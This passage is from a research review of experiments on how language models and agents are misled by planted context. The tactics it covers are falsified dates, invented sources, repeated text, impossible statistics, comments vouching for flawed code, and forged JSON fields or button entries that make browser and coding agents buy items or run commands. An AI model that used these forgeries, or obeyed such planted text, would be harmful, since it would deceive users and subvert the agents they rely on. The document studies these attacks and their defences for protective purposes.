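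On the same 128 pages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both models reason before they answer, which may partly explain this. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, cut its loss from 30.1 points to 11.1. But Nemotron-3-Nano, another open model, lost 51.8 points even with reasoning on.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected official recommendations in medicine, law, software and platform policy that were once correct but had since been replaced. For 50 of these, they showed four open models only the old document and changed the stated date of the question from one when the document still applied to one when it no longer did. The models' answers changed only slightly. When the prompt also stated when the old recommendation had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched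 to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

A date had a large effect in Chiang and Lee's experiment and a small one in this experiment. A likely reason is that picking the later of two dates is easy, whereas a model with a single dated document has to work out whether anything has replaced it. If so, a false date would matter most when a genuine record contradicts the planted one. If the assistant retrieves only the 2021 sheet, it may well repeat the sheet's figure whatever the date on it. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it.

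Large models' strong response to an explicit limit may also help explain why CorruptRAG still worked so often on GPT-5.5. Its planted document falsely presents the correct answer as outdated, and large models act on that kind of information.

### Government, newspapers and strangers

Chiang and Lee repeated their experiment with site names in place of dates. They attributed one page to Wikipedia and the other to WordPress, which hosts mostly personal blogs. GPT-4-turbo answered "no" to 80.0% of the invented questions when the page supporting "no" supposedly came from Wikipedia, and to 78.4% when it supposedly came from WordPress. Three models significantly favoured the page attributed to Wikipedia when they answered with a single word, but none did when they explained their answers. Yet the models rated Wikipedia as the more trustworthy site when asked directly.

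Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found a much clearer effect. They started from 373 fictional people, companies, buildings and other entities, with attributes such as a date of birth or a headquarters. From these they made 7,440 pairs of small tables that differ in a single value, with both values equally plausible. They then attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, named person or social media account, such as @GrantedMortal7505. They invented the sources so that what the models had learned about real ones wouldn't affect the results.

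Thirteen open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, had to choose between the two values, marked A and B. For each pair, the researchers first measured the probability of A in a context $C$ that named no sources. They then measured it in a context $C'$, which contained the same tables with a source for each. The source preference is the difference:

$$\mathrm{SP} = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C)$$

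The probabilities of A and B add up to 1. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.55 when neither table has a source. If this rises to 0.70 when A comes from a government registry and B from a social media account, the preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any bias the model already had toward one of the values. Schuster, Gautam and Markert averaged the result over all the pairs, with the tables in both orders.

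Every model favoured a table with a source over one marked as having none. When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 models ranked government and newspapers above people and social media accounts, and the combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. An academic title, which a supplier could easily add to the author field, made only a small difference. When the researchers offered "Can't be answered" as a third choice, most models rarely took it, although they had little basis for choosing either value.

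Several differences between the two experiments could account for the disagreement:

- Chiang and Lee counted changed answers, while Schuster and colleagues measured probabilities. A source can raise a probability from 0.55 to 0.70 without changing the answer.
- Chiang and Lee's pages argued for their conclusions, which gave a model other reasons to choose. The tables offered nothing to go on except the source.
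- Some of the 2024 models answered no to nearly everything, which left little room for a label to change the result. Claude 3 Haiku did so at least 97% of the time under every arrangement of the sites when it answered with a single word.
- A government agency and an anonymous account are further apart than two websites that both publish articles by volunteers or amateurs.

The models' age is probably not the main reason. Llama 3 8B, which is closely related to one of the 13 later models, was among the three that leaned towards Wikipedia in 2024. No one has yet tested these differences one at a time, so any ranking of their importance is a guess.

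Source names also affect recent models when they choose between real products. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web for goods, hotels and academic papers. All 12 models preferred Walmart, most preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia. The researchers also examined pairs in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other and the model chose only one. Models chose the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and types of search) when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from an avoided site. With the sites the other way round, they chose the worse item 2% of the time.

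Song and colleagues also tested the same items under different site names, because items from different sites can differ in ways that a list of requirements misses. In all three types of search, every model chose an item more often under a preferred site's name than under an avoided one. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) likewise reports that models sometimes chose by a source's name regardless of the content, and that simple instructions often failed to prevent this.

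### Repetition can outweigh the source

A supplier who can't pass as a government agency may still be able to upload the same claim twice. Schuster and colleagues paired one table from a government agency with a contradicting claim from social media, and presented the social media claim in three ways. The last column shows how much each way changed the models' average preference, compared with a single table on each side.

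| Social media's side | Which side the models favoured | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| One table, attributed to two accounts | government | 6 points |
| Two identical tables, from two accounts | social media | 34 points |
| Two identical tables, from the same account | social media | 30 points |

A second account made little difference by itself, even though two sources then agreed. A second copy of the table reversed the models' preference, even when it came from the same account and added no evidence. The models responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources.

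The simplest remedy is to delete duplicates before they reach the prompt, but this is harder when the copies are worded differently. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) tests models on groups of documents about controversial questions. It reports that rewordings of one argument can persuade a model more than distinct arguments for the same conclusion.

Telling models to assess the sources and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to respond to a repeated claim as it would to a single one. They used 1,500 conflict pairs, each in one prompt where both tables appeared once, $C'_U$, and another where one of them appeared twice, $C'_R$. The frozen original model $f_t$ served as the teacher for a trainable copy $f_s$. Training minimised

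$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_t(C'_U) \,\|\, f_s(C'_U)\big) + (1-\lambda)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_t(C'_U) \,\|\, f_s(C'_R)\big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and $\lambda$ was 0.2. The first term keeps the copy close to the original on ordinary prompts. The second makes its answer to a prompt with repetition match the original's answer to the prompt without it. SecPO uses a similar idea against injected instructions.

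The training examples used only newspapers and named people, while the test used government agencies and social media accounts. The researchers also added an instruction to consider credibility. When a table with no source appeared twice against a government table, the effect of repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table. Against social media accounts, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

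These results come from multiple-choice questions about short tables, so the method may work less well on ordinary documents. The method also deliberately preserves the model's preference for government sources. A model trained this way would resist a supplier who uploads the same sheet five times, but not one who gets a sheet accepted with a government agency falsely named as its source.

### Human authors and human users

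Two further experiments concern authorship. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 ten documents per question, only one of which contained the answer. The models had to answer and cite the documents they used. The researchers labelled each document as written by a human or a language model, then swapped the labels.

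Models cited sources more accurately when the document with the answer was labelled as human-written and the other nine as machine-written than when the labels were reversed. The difference was between 3 and 18 percentage points, depending on the model, the questions and the measure, and it remained when humans had written all ten documents. In that test, 57.4% of Llama 3's citations pointed to the right document with the helpful labels and 45.7% with the labels reversed. The share of correct answers hardly changed, falling only from 80.8% to 78.4% when the labels were reversed.

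A false author can therefore affect which record the assistant cites, and so where an engineer looks to check an answer. But Abolghasemi and colleagues compared only human authors with machine authors, so their results don't show what would happen if a supplier named the pump maker's own engineering department as the author.

*LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Authority Bias Detection Dataset, which treats the user as the authority. Each question comes with two passages that differ only in the answer, one in the user's message and the other in the section for retrieved documents. Mistral answered wrongly 19.8% of the time when the user's passage was false, but only 2.5% of the time when the retrieved passage was. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 21.5% and 6.1%.

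Trust in humans is only one possible explanation. The model may just have been following the user's request to read the enclosed passage and answer from it. The order of the passages also affected at least one model, Vicuna. Its error rates were 32.8% and 9.7% when the retrieved passage came first, but 20.1% and 18.6% when the user's passage came first. Li and colleagues still conclude that order isn't a significant factor, because the user's passage remained the more misleading of the two.

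The pump maker's supplier can't write in the user's message. But when an engineer pastes the supplier's sheet into the chat and asks about it, the sheet's false figure becomes part of that message, where these models were most likely to accept it.

### When the label is false

Preferring the newer of two sheets is a sensible rule, and so is preferring a public agency to an anonymous account. If both sheets for the seal have their true dates, a model that goes by the date gives the engineer the correct limit of 90 °C, while a model that ignores dates has to guess. After the supplier changes the date on the old sheet, the same rule leads the first model to the wrong limit, 120 °C, because it can't distinguish a false date from a true one.

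Training a model to give dates less weight would also make it miss genuine corrections. Even if 99 in 100 dates in a company's records are accurate, that gives little protection, because the supplier chooses which one to falsify and will pick one that determines the model's answer.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 resisted a misleading date in Oh and colleagues' test, but that doesn't show they would resist the supplier's false date. The date in the test was irrelevant, and the prompt also contained the true editing times, which the models could use instead. The supplier falsifies the date that the model ought to use. A model that has become better at identifying the relevant date might even follow a false one more reliably.

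Wrong dates can also cause errors in software that sorts documents by date. Ahmed and colleagues tested a reranker that favours recent documents. With accurate dates, it cut the rate at which outdated documents overturned correct answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but wrong dates could make it favour the outdated documents.

A false author may be easier to catch than a false date. If the old sheet names the pump maker's engineering department as its author, the record's source field is still "supplier portal", which the supplier can't change. A model could notice the mismatch, although none of these experiments tested that. The false date contradicts nothing else in its record. Even the true upload time wouldn't expose it, because the supplier did upload the file in October 2026. The company would need to compare the text with the copy it received in 2021.

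## Fabricated statistics, citations and notes of approval

A supplier can also make a false claim look reliable without changing any metadata. Next to the outdated limit of 120 °C, the sheet could describe a test on 2,400 seals, cite a laboratory report that doesn't exist, or state that the pump maker's safety team has approved the figure. Models gave such additions a great deal of weight in some experiments and almost ignored them in others.

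### Statistics that cannot be right

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, placed models in an invented workplace chat where four sources disagree about a number. Depending on the scenario, investors want a company's customer retention rate, a marketing team wants the return on an advertising campaign, or a health department wants the share of people with a disease. The sources are a senior colleague, an outside institution, a third party and an in-house analyst, and the model has to settle on one estimate. The analyst's message comes in six forms.

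| Form of the message | Example from the investment scenario |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | The analyst's model gives 75% |
| Suitable method, no statistics | The same, based on 18 months of sales records for 2,400 accounts |
| Suitable method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 72–78% |
| Suitable method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 74.97–75.03% |
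| Unsuitable method, no statistics | Technical terms that don't fit the task |
| Unsuitable method, with statistics | The same terms, with a measure of fit |

A confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate is, and it narrows as the sample grows. For a rate of 75% among 2,400 accounts, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 2400} \approx 0.0088$, so the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. The analyst would need about 8 million accounts to get the impossibly narrow interval.

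The flaws in the other two scenarios take more expertise to spot. The marketing analyst ran an experiment on 14 regions and reports a p-value of 0.00003 (the probability of getting such a strong result by chance). There are only 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two equal groups, so this kind of test can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The health analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between measurements that are too noisy to correlate above about 0.75.

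To measure how far a model follows the analyst, Pradhan and Goley use the Source Preference Index:

$$\mathrm{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate, $a$ is the analyst's figure and $c$ is the average of the other sources. The index is 0 if the model sides with the others and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure. In one trial, the others put the disease at 2.5%, 3.0% and 2.8%, an average of 2.77%, while the analyst said 10.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 8.5%, so the index was

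$$\frac{8.5 - 2.77}{10.5 - 2.77} = \frac{5.73}{7.73} \approx 0.74$$

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding a suitable method and valid statistics to a bare claim raised the index by an average of 0.445 across six models. Part of that increase came from the method and part from the statistics. Impossible statistics produced about 74% of the increase that came from valid ones. For instance, if valid statistics raised the index from 0.50 to 0.60, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.57.

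Messages with unsuitable methods had little influence, which suggests that jargon alone doesn't sway these models. But those messages also included less information about where the data came from, which may have reduced their influence too. Disclosing a source's conflict of interest changed the index by only 0.018.

### Whether the models could see the flaw

Pradhan and Goley also showed each model the analyst's message alone and asked for a statistical review. The models criticised every message, including the valid ones, so a review counted as correct only if it named the specific flaw. The table compares these reviews with the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence in the chat. Equal weighting would give each source 25%.

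| Scenario and model | Named the flaw when reviewing | Share with no statistics | Share with valid statistics | Share with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Investment, Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Investment, GPT-5.4 | 100% | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Marketing, Opus 4.5 | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Marketing, Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 77% | 87% | 88% |
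| Marketing, GPT-5.4 | 23% | 67% | 72% | 76% |
| Health, Opus 4.5 | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Health, Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Health, GPT-5.4 | 20% | 61% | 69% | 76% |

The average is 74%, but the scenarios differ widely. Pradhan and Goley argue that a rational reader would treat impossible statistics as no better than none. These three models did almost exactly that in the investment scenario, although a stricter reader might trust an analyst less after seeing an impossible interval. In the marketing scenario, the models rarely recognised the flaw even when reviewing the message alone, so they had little skill to apply in the chat.

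The health scenario is the clearest failure. Opus and Sonnet nearly always named the flaw in a review, but in the chat the analyst had more influence with the impossible correlation than with the valid one.

### Doubting a number and using it anyway

Five of the models expose their written reasoning, and Pradhan and Goley had another model check it for doubts about the impossible statistics. Opus questioned them in 15.4% of investment trials and in less than 2% of trials in each other scenario. When it raised a doubt in the investment scenario, it still endorsed the analyst 65% of the time. In one trial, it called the interval "extraordinarily narrow", then described the analyst's figure as the "most methodologically rigorous" and adopted it. These percentages are rough, because in 19 of 100 sampled traces the checking model and a human disagreed about whether a doubt was present.

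When asked only which source they would rely on most, and not for an estimate, the models chose the analyst with impossible statistics 76–100% of the time, so they weren't just drawn to a precise-looking number. Opus was again less swayed in the investment scenario, where it chose the analyst 94% of the time without statistics and 52% with impossible ones.

Pradhan and Goley then looked for signs of the flaw inside Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1. They trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations) on one scenario and tested them on another. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

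| What the probe had to tell apart | Qwen3 32B | OLMo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable and unsuitable methods, in the chat | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Valid and impossible statistics, message alone | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Valid and impossible statistics, in the chat | 0.52 | 0.56 |

They conclude that the models encode the validity of the numbers when they see the message alone, but that the chat suppresses this signal. The evidence for a general sense of validity is weaker than the table suggests, because the scores in the lower two rows count a consistently wrong probe as successful, and several probes involving the health scenario were consistently wrong. During the chat, a probe trained and tested on the investment scenario still scored 0.995 in OLMo, so that model registered the impossible interval in some form, though the probe may have recognised only the unusual digits.

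### A checklist for the model

If a model can find a flaw when asked to review a message, an instruction to check every source might help. Pradhan and Goley first tried a general request for critical thinking, which had little effect. They then tried a checklist that named the kinds of error in the experiment, though an ordinary developer wouldn't know these in advance. The table gives the Source Preference Index before and after they added the checklist.

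| Model | Impossible statistics: before | After | Valid statistics: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

The checklist also made Opus and Sonnet trust valid evidence considerably less. Still, Pradhan and Goley's description of the overall result as blanket scepticism is too harsh on the three strongest models. GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.22 on impossible statistics but only 0.04 on valid ones, and Opus's gap between the two grew from almost nothing to 0.22. OLMo and Qwen followed the analyst more closely after getting the checklist, even when the statistics were impossible.

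### Invented academic evidence

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection*, had a language model turn false or prejudiced statements into longer passages with made-up statistics, case studies and authoritative wording. They put each passage into the prompt and asked a related question. GPT-4o scored the answer from 1 (contradicted the original statement) to 10 (fully supported it).

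| Average score, before and after | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about brands | 2.6 → 9.5 | 2.3 → 9.5 | 2.5 → 9.5 |
| Medical misinformation | 2.6 → 9.0 | 2.1 → 8.9 | 3.1 → 9.1 |
| Racial stereotypes | 2.4 → 8.6 | 1.6 → 6.9 | 2.6 → 9.2 |

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to write these passages. Across all eleven categories of statement, the passages raised the average score by 4.6 to 7.9 points. The questions didn't have to mention the topic directly; a request to evaluate job candidates, for example, could bring out a planted stereotype. Yang and colleagues also tested newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The safety classifier that screens GPT-5.4's input reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

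The size of the shift is weak evidence of belief, however. Besides presenting the evidence, the prompt instructed the model to begin its answer with the planted statement and argue for it whenever the question was relevant. A high score may therefore show only that the model followed an injected instruction. Someone who runs a chatbot on another company's model and can write the chatbot's hidden prompt could use this attack. The pump maker's supplier could plant only the passage, and the scores don't show how well the passage would work by itself.

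### Comments that vouch for unsafe code

Notes of approval had much less effect in some tests of code review. For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs, each with one security flaw, and asked eight models to find it. One version of each program had no comments. Another had comments stating that a security team had audited the code, citing an invented ticket number and telling the reader not to report the flaw.

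Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the flaws without the comments and 94% with them. GPT-5.2 went from 93.0% to 91.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 91.9%. Weaker models were equally resistant. Llama 3.3 70B missed 12 flaws only when the comments were present, but found 11 others only when they were present. None of the eight models' detection rates changed significantly under McNemar's test.

Thornton suggests that models can compare a comment with what the code does, and that they have seen many mismatched comments in training. The programs were also easy to check, since most had 15 to 60 lines and ordinary scanning software could find every flaw. With 100 programs, the experiment could detect a change of about ten percentage points but might miss a five-point change.

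The comments were also fixed in advance, whereas *ALIBI* (2026) reports that comments tailored to the detector's reasoning consistently suppressed correct warnings. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) analysed 100 malicious or abusive programs and reports that a weaker model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67% with as few as 20 comments, while models treated programs with more than 1,000 comments as suspicious.

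Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, changed only the information around the code, such as the author's credentials or the verdict of an earlier scan. This affected all eight models they tested. In a simulated review system, forged commit details and a fabricated scan report suppressed detection of up to 97% of the flaws that a model had previously found. Flaws that require reasoning about what the code means were generally 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible as those with a recognisable pattern. This may partly explain the disagreement with Thornton, who tested mostly flaws with recognisable patterns.

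### A false correction beside a proved result

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, tested whether a language model ignores a note that contradicts a mathematically verified result. A program called a solver determined whether any combination of true and false values could satisfy a given logical formula, and a separate check confirmed its verdict. The model then had to report the conclusion to the user. The "narration gap" is this last step, which the check doesn't cover.

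Huang and Deng planted a false correction either in the formula's text or in a note beside the result, and used a blunt and a subtler wording in each place. The table gives the share of cases in which five open-weight models reported the opposite of the verified conclusion.

| Place and wording | Ordinary prompt | Hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the formula, blunt | 70% | 7% |
| Inside the formula, subtler | 47% | 14% |
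| Note beside the result, blunt | 57% | 17% |
| Note beside the result, subtler | 71% | 18% |
| All four | 61% | 14% |

Neither the place nor the wording made much difference by itself. Blunt wording worked better inside the formula, while the subtler wording, which contained no command, worked better in the note. Individual models differed more. Qwen 2.5 14B accepted the subtler note 58% of the time but never the blunt one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model, reversed the conclusion in 88–96% of cases with every combination of place and wording. Without a planted correction, only Llama 3.1 8B reached any wrong conclusions, four in total.

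In 57% of the successful attacks under the ordinary prompt, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. Software that checked only whether the verdict appeared in the answer would have accepted these answers.

The hardened prompt labeled the formula and notes as untrusted and the solver's verdict as authoritative. It gave less protection when the attacker planned for it. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time with a note that the warning didn't apply to the current item, and 22% of the time with a note written as if from a higher authority. Huang and Deng tested only models with up to 20 billion parameters, so stronger models might resist better.

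### Being able to check and actually checking

The results may be mixed because models resist a false assurance when they can check it against something else in the prompt. A reviewer that has the code can see whether a flaw is there, but a model that reads about a survey of 2,400 accounts can't examine the accounts.

In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) had a model examine a disk containing photographs of a rhinoceros and a planted note that labelled the animal a triceratops. The model couldn't open the photographs and reported a triceratops. When the researchers supplied the images, Gemma 4 12B pointed out that the note contradicted them, but a second model was still misled. The note also contained instructions, and the results are single demonstrations rather than measured rates.

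Access to the evidence can't be the whole explanation. The impossible interval contradicts the sample size in the same message, and Huang and Deng's models had access to both the formula and the verified verdict. Checking the formula would have been laborious, since ten variables allow 1,024 combinations, but relying on the verdict required no calculation.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested the explanation more directly by giving models false notes that the models could always check. The study used pairs of real C or C++ functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. For the flawed function, a note presented as coming from an analysis tool stated that the missing safety check was there, and for the repaired function, a note stated that the newly added check was missing. They compared each false note with a true note about the same operation.

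False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it. Liu and Gao argue that an alarm makes the model look for the supposedly missing check and find it, whereas an assurance gives it no reason to look. In a replication on seven new models, false assurances again moved verdicts towards their claim more than false alarms did.

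Telling models to treat the notes sceptically didn't reliably help. Liu and Gao also had a model check each note against the code in a separate step, then passed on the refuted notes. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant. This fits Pradhan and Goley's health scenario, in which models found the flaw when reviewing was their only task but overlooked it when they had to produce an estimate.

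Thornton's comments were also assurances, but they had almost no effect, probably because the flaws in his code were obvious enough for a model to notice without deciding to check. Real functions are harder to judge, and models may also trust a note from an analysis tool more than a programmer's comment.

The pump maker's assistant could check an approval in the body of the supplier's sheet against the record's status field, which still reads "unreviewed". It could also calculate that a margin of error is too small for the number of seals tested. But both statements are reassuring, so the model may never check either one. The supplier is even less likely to be caught over the citation, because nothing in the record shows whether the laboratory report exists.

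## Forged fields and labels that pass for the application's own

A supplier who can't change a record's status field can still format text in the body to look like one. If the model mistakes that text for the application's own label, the record appears to have passed a review that never took place.

### How a parser and a model read the same record

Programs often exchange records in a fixed format such as JSON, which puts quotation marks around each piece of text and braces around each record. A parser reads the format by following exact rules about these separating characters, called delimiters. If a supplier types a quotation mark in the body of a sheet, the application escapes it by putting a backslash in front of it, so the parser treats it as ordinary text. Older attacks of this kind, such as SQL injection against databases, work only if the attacker's text contains exactly the delimiters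 that the parser recognises.

A language model has no such rules and infers the structure from its resemblance to other text. As Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking Context Injection on Interactive Large Language Models*, point out, models process structured text by its meaning and don't strictly follow its syntax, so an imitation doesn't have to match the original format. In outline, a forged record looks like this:

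```
<record>
source: supplier portal
status: unreviewed
body: [product details] [text laid out like a second record, with its own status]
</record>
```

A parser treats everything in the body as a single value, so it finds one record here with one status, but a model may find a second record with whatever status the supplier chose. Choi and colleagues call this misreading agent data injection.

### Forged values on six models

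Choi and colleagues measured how often this works on six models from the second half of 2025. They gave each model a tool's output, such as a list of emails, calendar events or comments, and asked a simple question about it, for example who wrote the first comment or how many events there were. The output was either JSON or a simplified web page. The attacker's text was in a field that an outsider could fill in, and the attack succeeded if the model returned the forged value.

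| Model | JSON | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

In the JSON tests, escaping protected the parser but not the model. The web agents that the researchers imitated don't escape their delimiters at all, so the attacker could use the real ones, which probably explains the higher rates on web pages. The web figures are rough, since they are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 15 attacks.

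Exact delimiters mattered little in JSON. When Choi and colleagues replaced them with similar characters or unrelated symbols, GPT-5.2 still returned the forged value in 35.8–43.3% of cases. On web pages, inexact delimiters lowered the rate from 100% to between 20.0% and 53.3%. Whether the forgery formed a valid record had a clearer effect. In JSON, complete and well-formed fake records succeeded in 31.3–43.3% of cases across the six models, while loose fields succeeded in 11.8–20.0%.

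### Forgeries in real products

Choi and colleagues also demonstrated such attacks on products in use. Browser agents such as Claude in Chrome give the model a numbered list of the buttons on a page, and the model replies with the number of the one to click. A stranger's product review could imitate an entry in that list and reuse the number of a real button. An agent trying to open more reviews would then click "Buy Now" instead. The attack worked on three browser agents but failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which identifies buttons by random codes that the reviewer can't predict.

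Three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, had a similar weakness. A developer might tell such an agent to apply only fixes that a project's maintainers recommend. In one demonstration, a stranger's comment included text that looked like a separate comment from a maintainer, and the agents ran the command that the fake comment recommended. In another, the description of a proposed code change imitated the record of a completed check, and the agents accepted the change without looking at the actual code.

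These agents ask the user to confirm before they act. But the coding agents based their explanations on the forged record, so a user who relied on the explanation would have seen a good reason to agree. The demonstrations show that the attacks were possible in these products, but not how often they would succeed. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

### What the defences stopped and what they cost

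Random field names work on the same principle as the codes in Atlas. For each request, the application adds six random characters to every field name and tells the model to trust only fields that have them. This reduced the success rate of forgeries in JSON to between 0% and 3.0%. On web pages, where the application randomised the button numbers, no forgery succeeded unless the attacker had the right code.

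With the right code, web forgeries succeeded in 60% to 100% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 73.3% of them, compared with 33.3% when there was no defence, so a leaked code may be worse than no code. In JSON, even forgeries with the right characters succeeded at most 3.0% of the time. This is hard to explain, since a field forged this way should look genuine.

Another defence is to strip quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from everything an outsider wrote. Many characters can serve as imitation delimiters, so the filter has to remove a wide range of them, including some used in web addresses and file paths. Stripping cut the success rate of forgeries to 0–3.0% in JSON and 0–26.7% on web pages. But the share of ordinary questions that models answered correctly also fell, from 81–85% to 68–72% in JSON and from 98–100% to 67–81% on web pages.

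Choi and colleagues tested whole agents by adding 108 forgeries to AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, and running them on GPT-5.2 alongside the benchmark's 935 injected instructions. With no added defence, the forgeries succeeded in 49.1% of cases and the instructions in 0.2%. The instructions were already published and developers had trained models against similar attacks, while the forgeries were new. The gap therefore shows what current training covers, but it doesn't prove that models couldn't learn to resist forgeries.

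The researchers then tried several published defences, including Progent, which checks each action against a policy, and CaMeL, which can record where every value came from and what it influenced. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Defence | Forgeries that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
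| Random field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with strict data-flow tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

Strict tracking stopped every forgery, but the agent could do fewer than half as many ordinary tasks. Random names gave less protection than in the earlier test because some tasks involve a whole list. For example, an agent adding up all the transactions in an account included a fake one, even though the fake one's field names lacked the random characters.

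Defences that look for signs of an attacker's task did worst. A classifier that screened incoming text flagged none of the 108 forgeries, although it caught 34.9% of the injected instructions. Another defence used a model to check whether the agent's actions matched the user's request, and they usually did. This defence let 94 forgeries through and referred 14 to a human, giving the right reason in only one case. Separating the model that plans from the model that reads documents still let 25.0% of forgeries succeed, because the reading model passed on the forged values.

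### Why a style can outweigh a tag

Ye and colleagues reached their finding that style can outweigh role tags by training probes on models' internal activations. They took ordinary web text and wrapped the same passages in the tags for five roles: the system, the user, a tool, the model's reasoning and its answer. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only what each tag does to the activations. For a token $t$ with activations $h_t$, the probe then gives a score for how far the model represents that token as the user's:

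$$\mathrm{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t)$$

They applied the probes to text from 200 real conversations in four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. When they moved the users' messages into tags for tool output, userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and the corresponding score for tool output never exceeded 20%. If the tags determined userness, it would have dropped to nearly zero.

The same thing happened with a model's own reasoning. In a conversation about gardening, text in the style of the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning when it had the correct tags, 83% when it had no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was inside a user tag.

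A plain statement about who is speaking also affected the scores. Ye and colleagues put one fixed command into web pages with 212 framings, some of which falsely claimed that the command came from the user. The framings with this claim made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by userness. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

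The probes tested roles, not metadata fields. But fields lack the special tokens that protect roles, so if models confuse roles, they are likely to confuse genuine fields with imitations too.

### The same false answer under different labels

A label can also change how much weight a model gives to the text after it. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) took 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with up to ten options per question. They added a sentence giving a wrong answer and changed only the word before that sentence. The last three columns show how often each model gave that wrong answer.

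| Model | Correct without the false sentence | No label | "Instruction" | "Example" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.4% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

With the label "Reference", GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer in 80.2% of cases, only slightly more than with no label. The label "Example" had a larger effect, leading models to disregard a sentence they would otherwise have accepted. A label's authority can't explain all of the high rates, because Llama 3 adopted the false answer most often, in 88.4% of cases, when the label was the meaningless word "Zorple".

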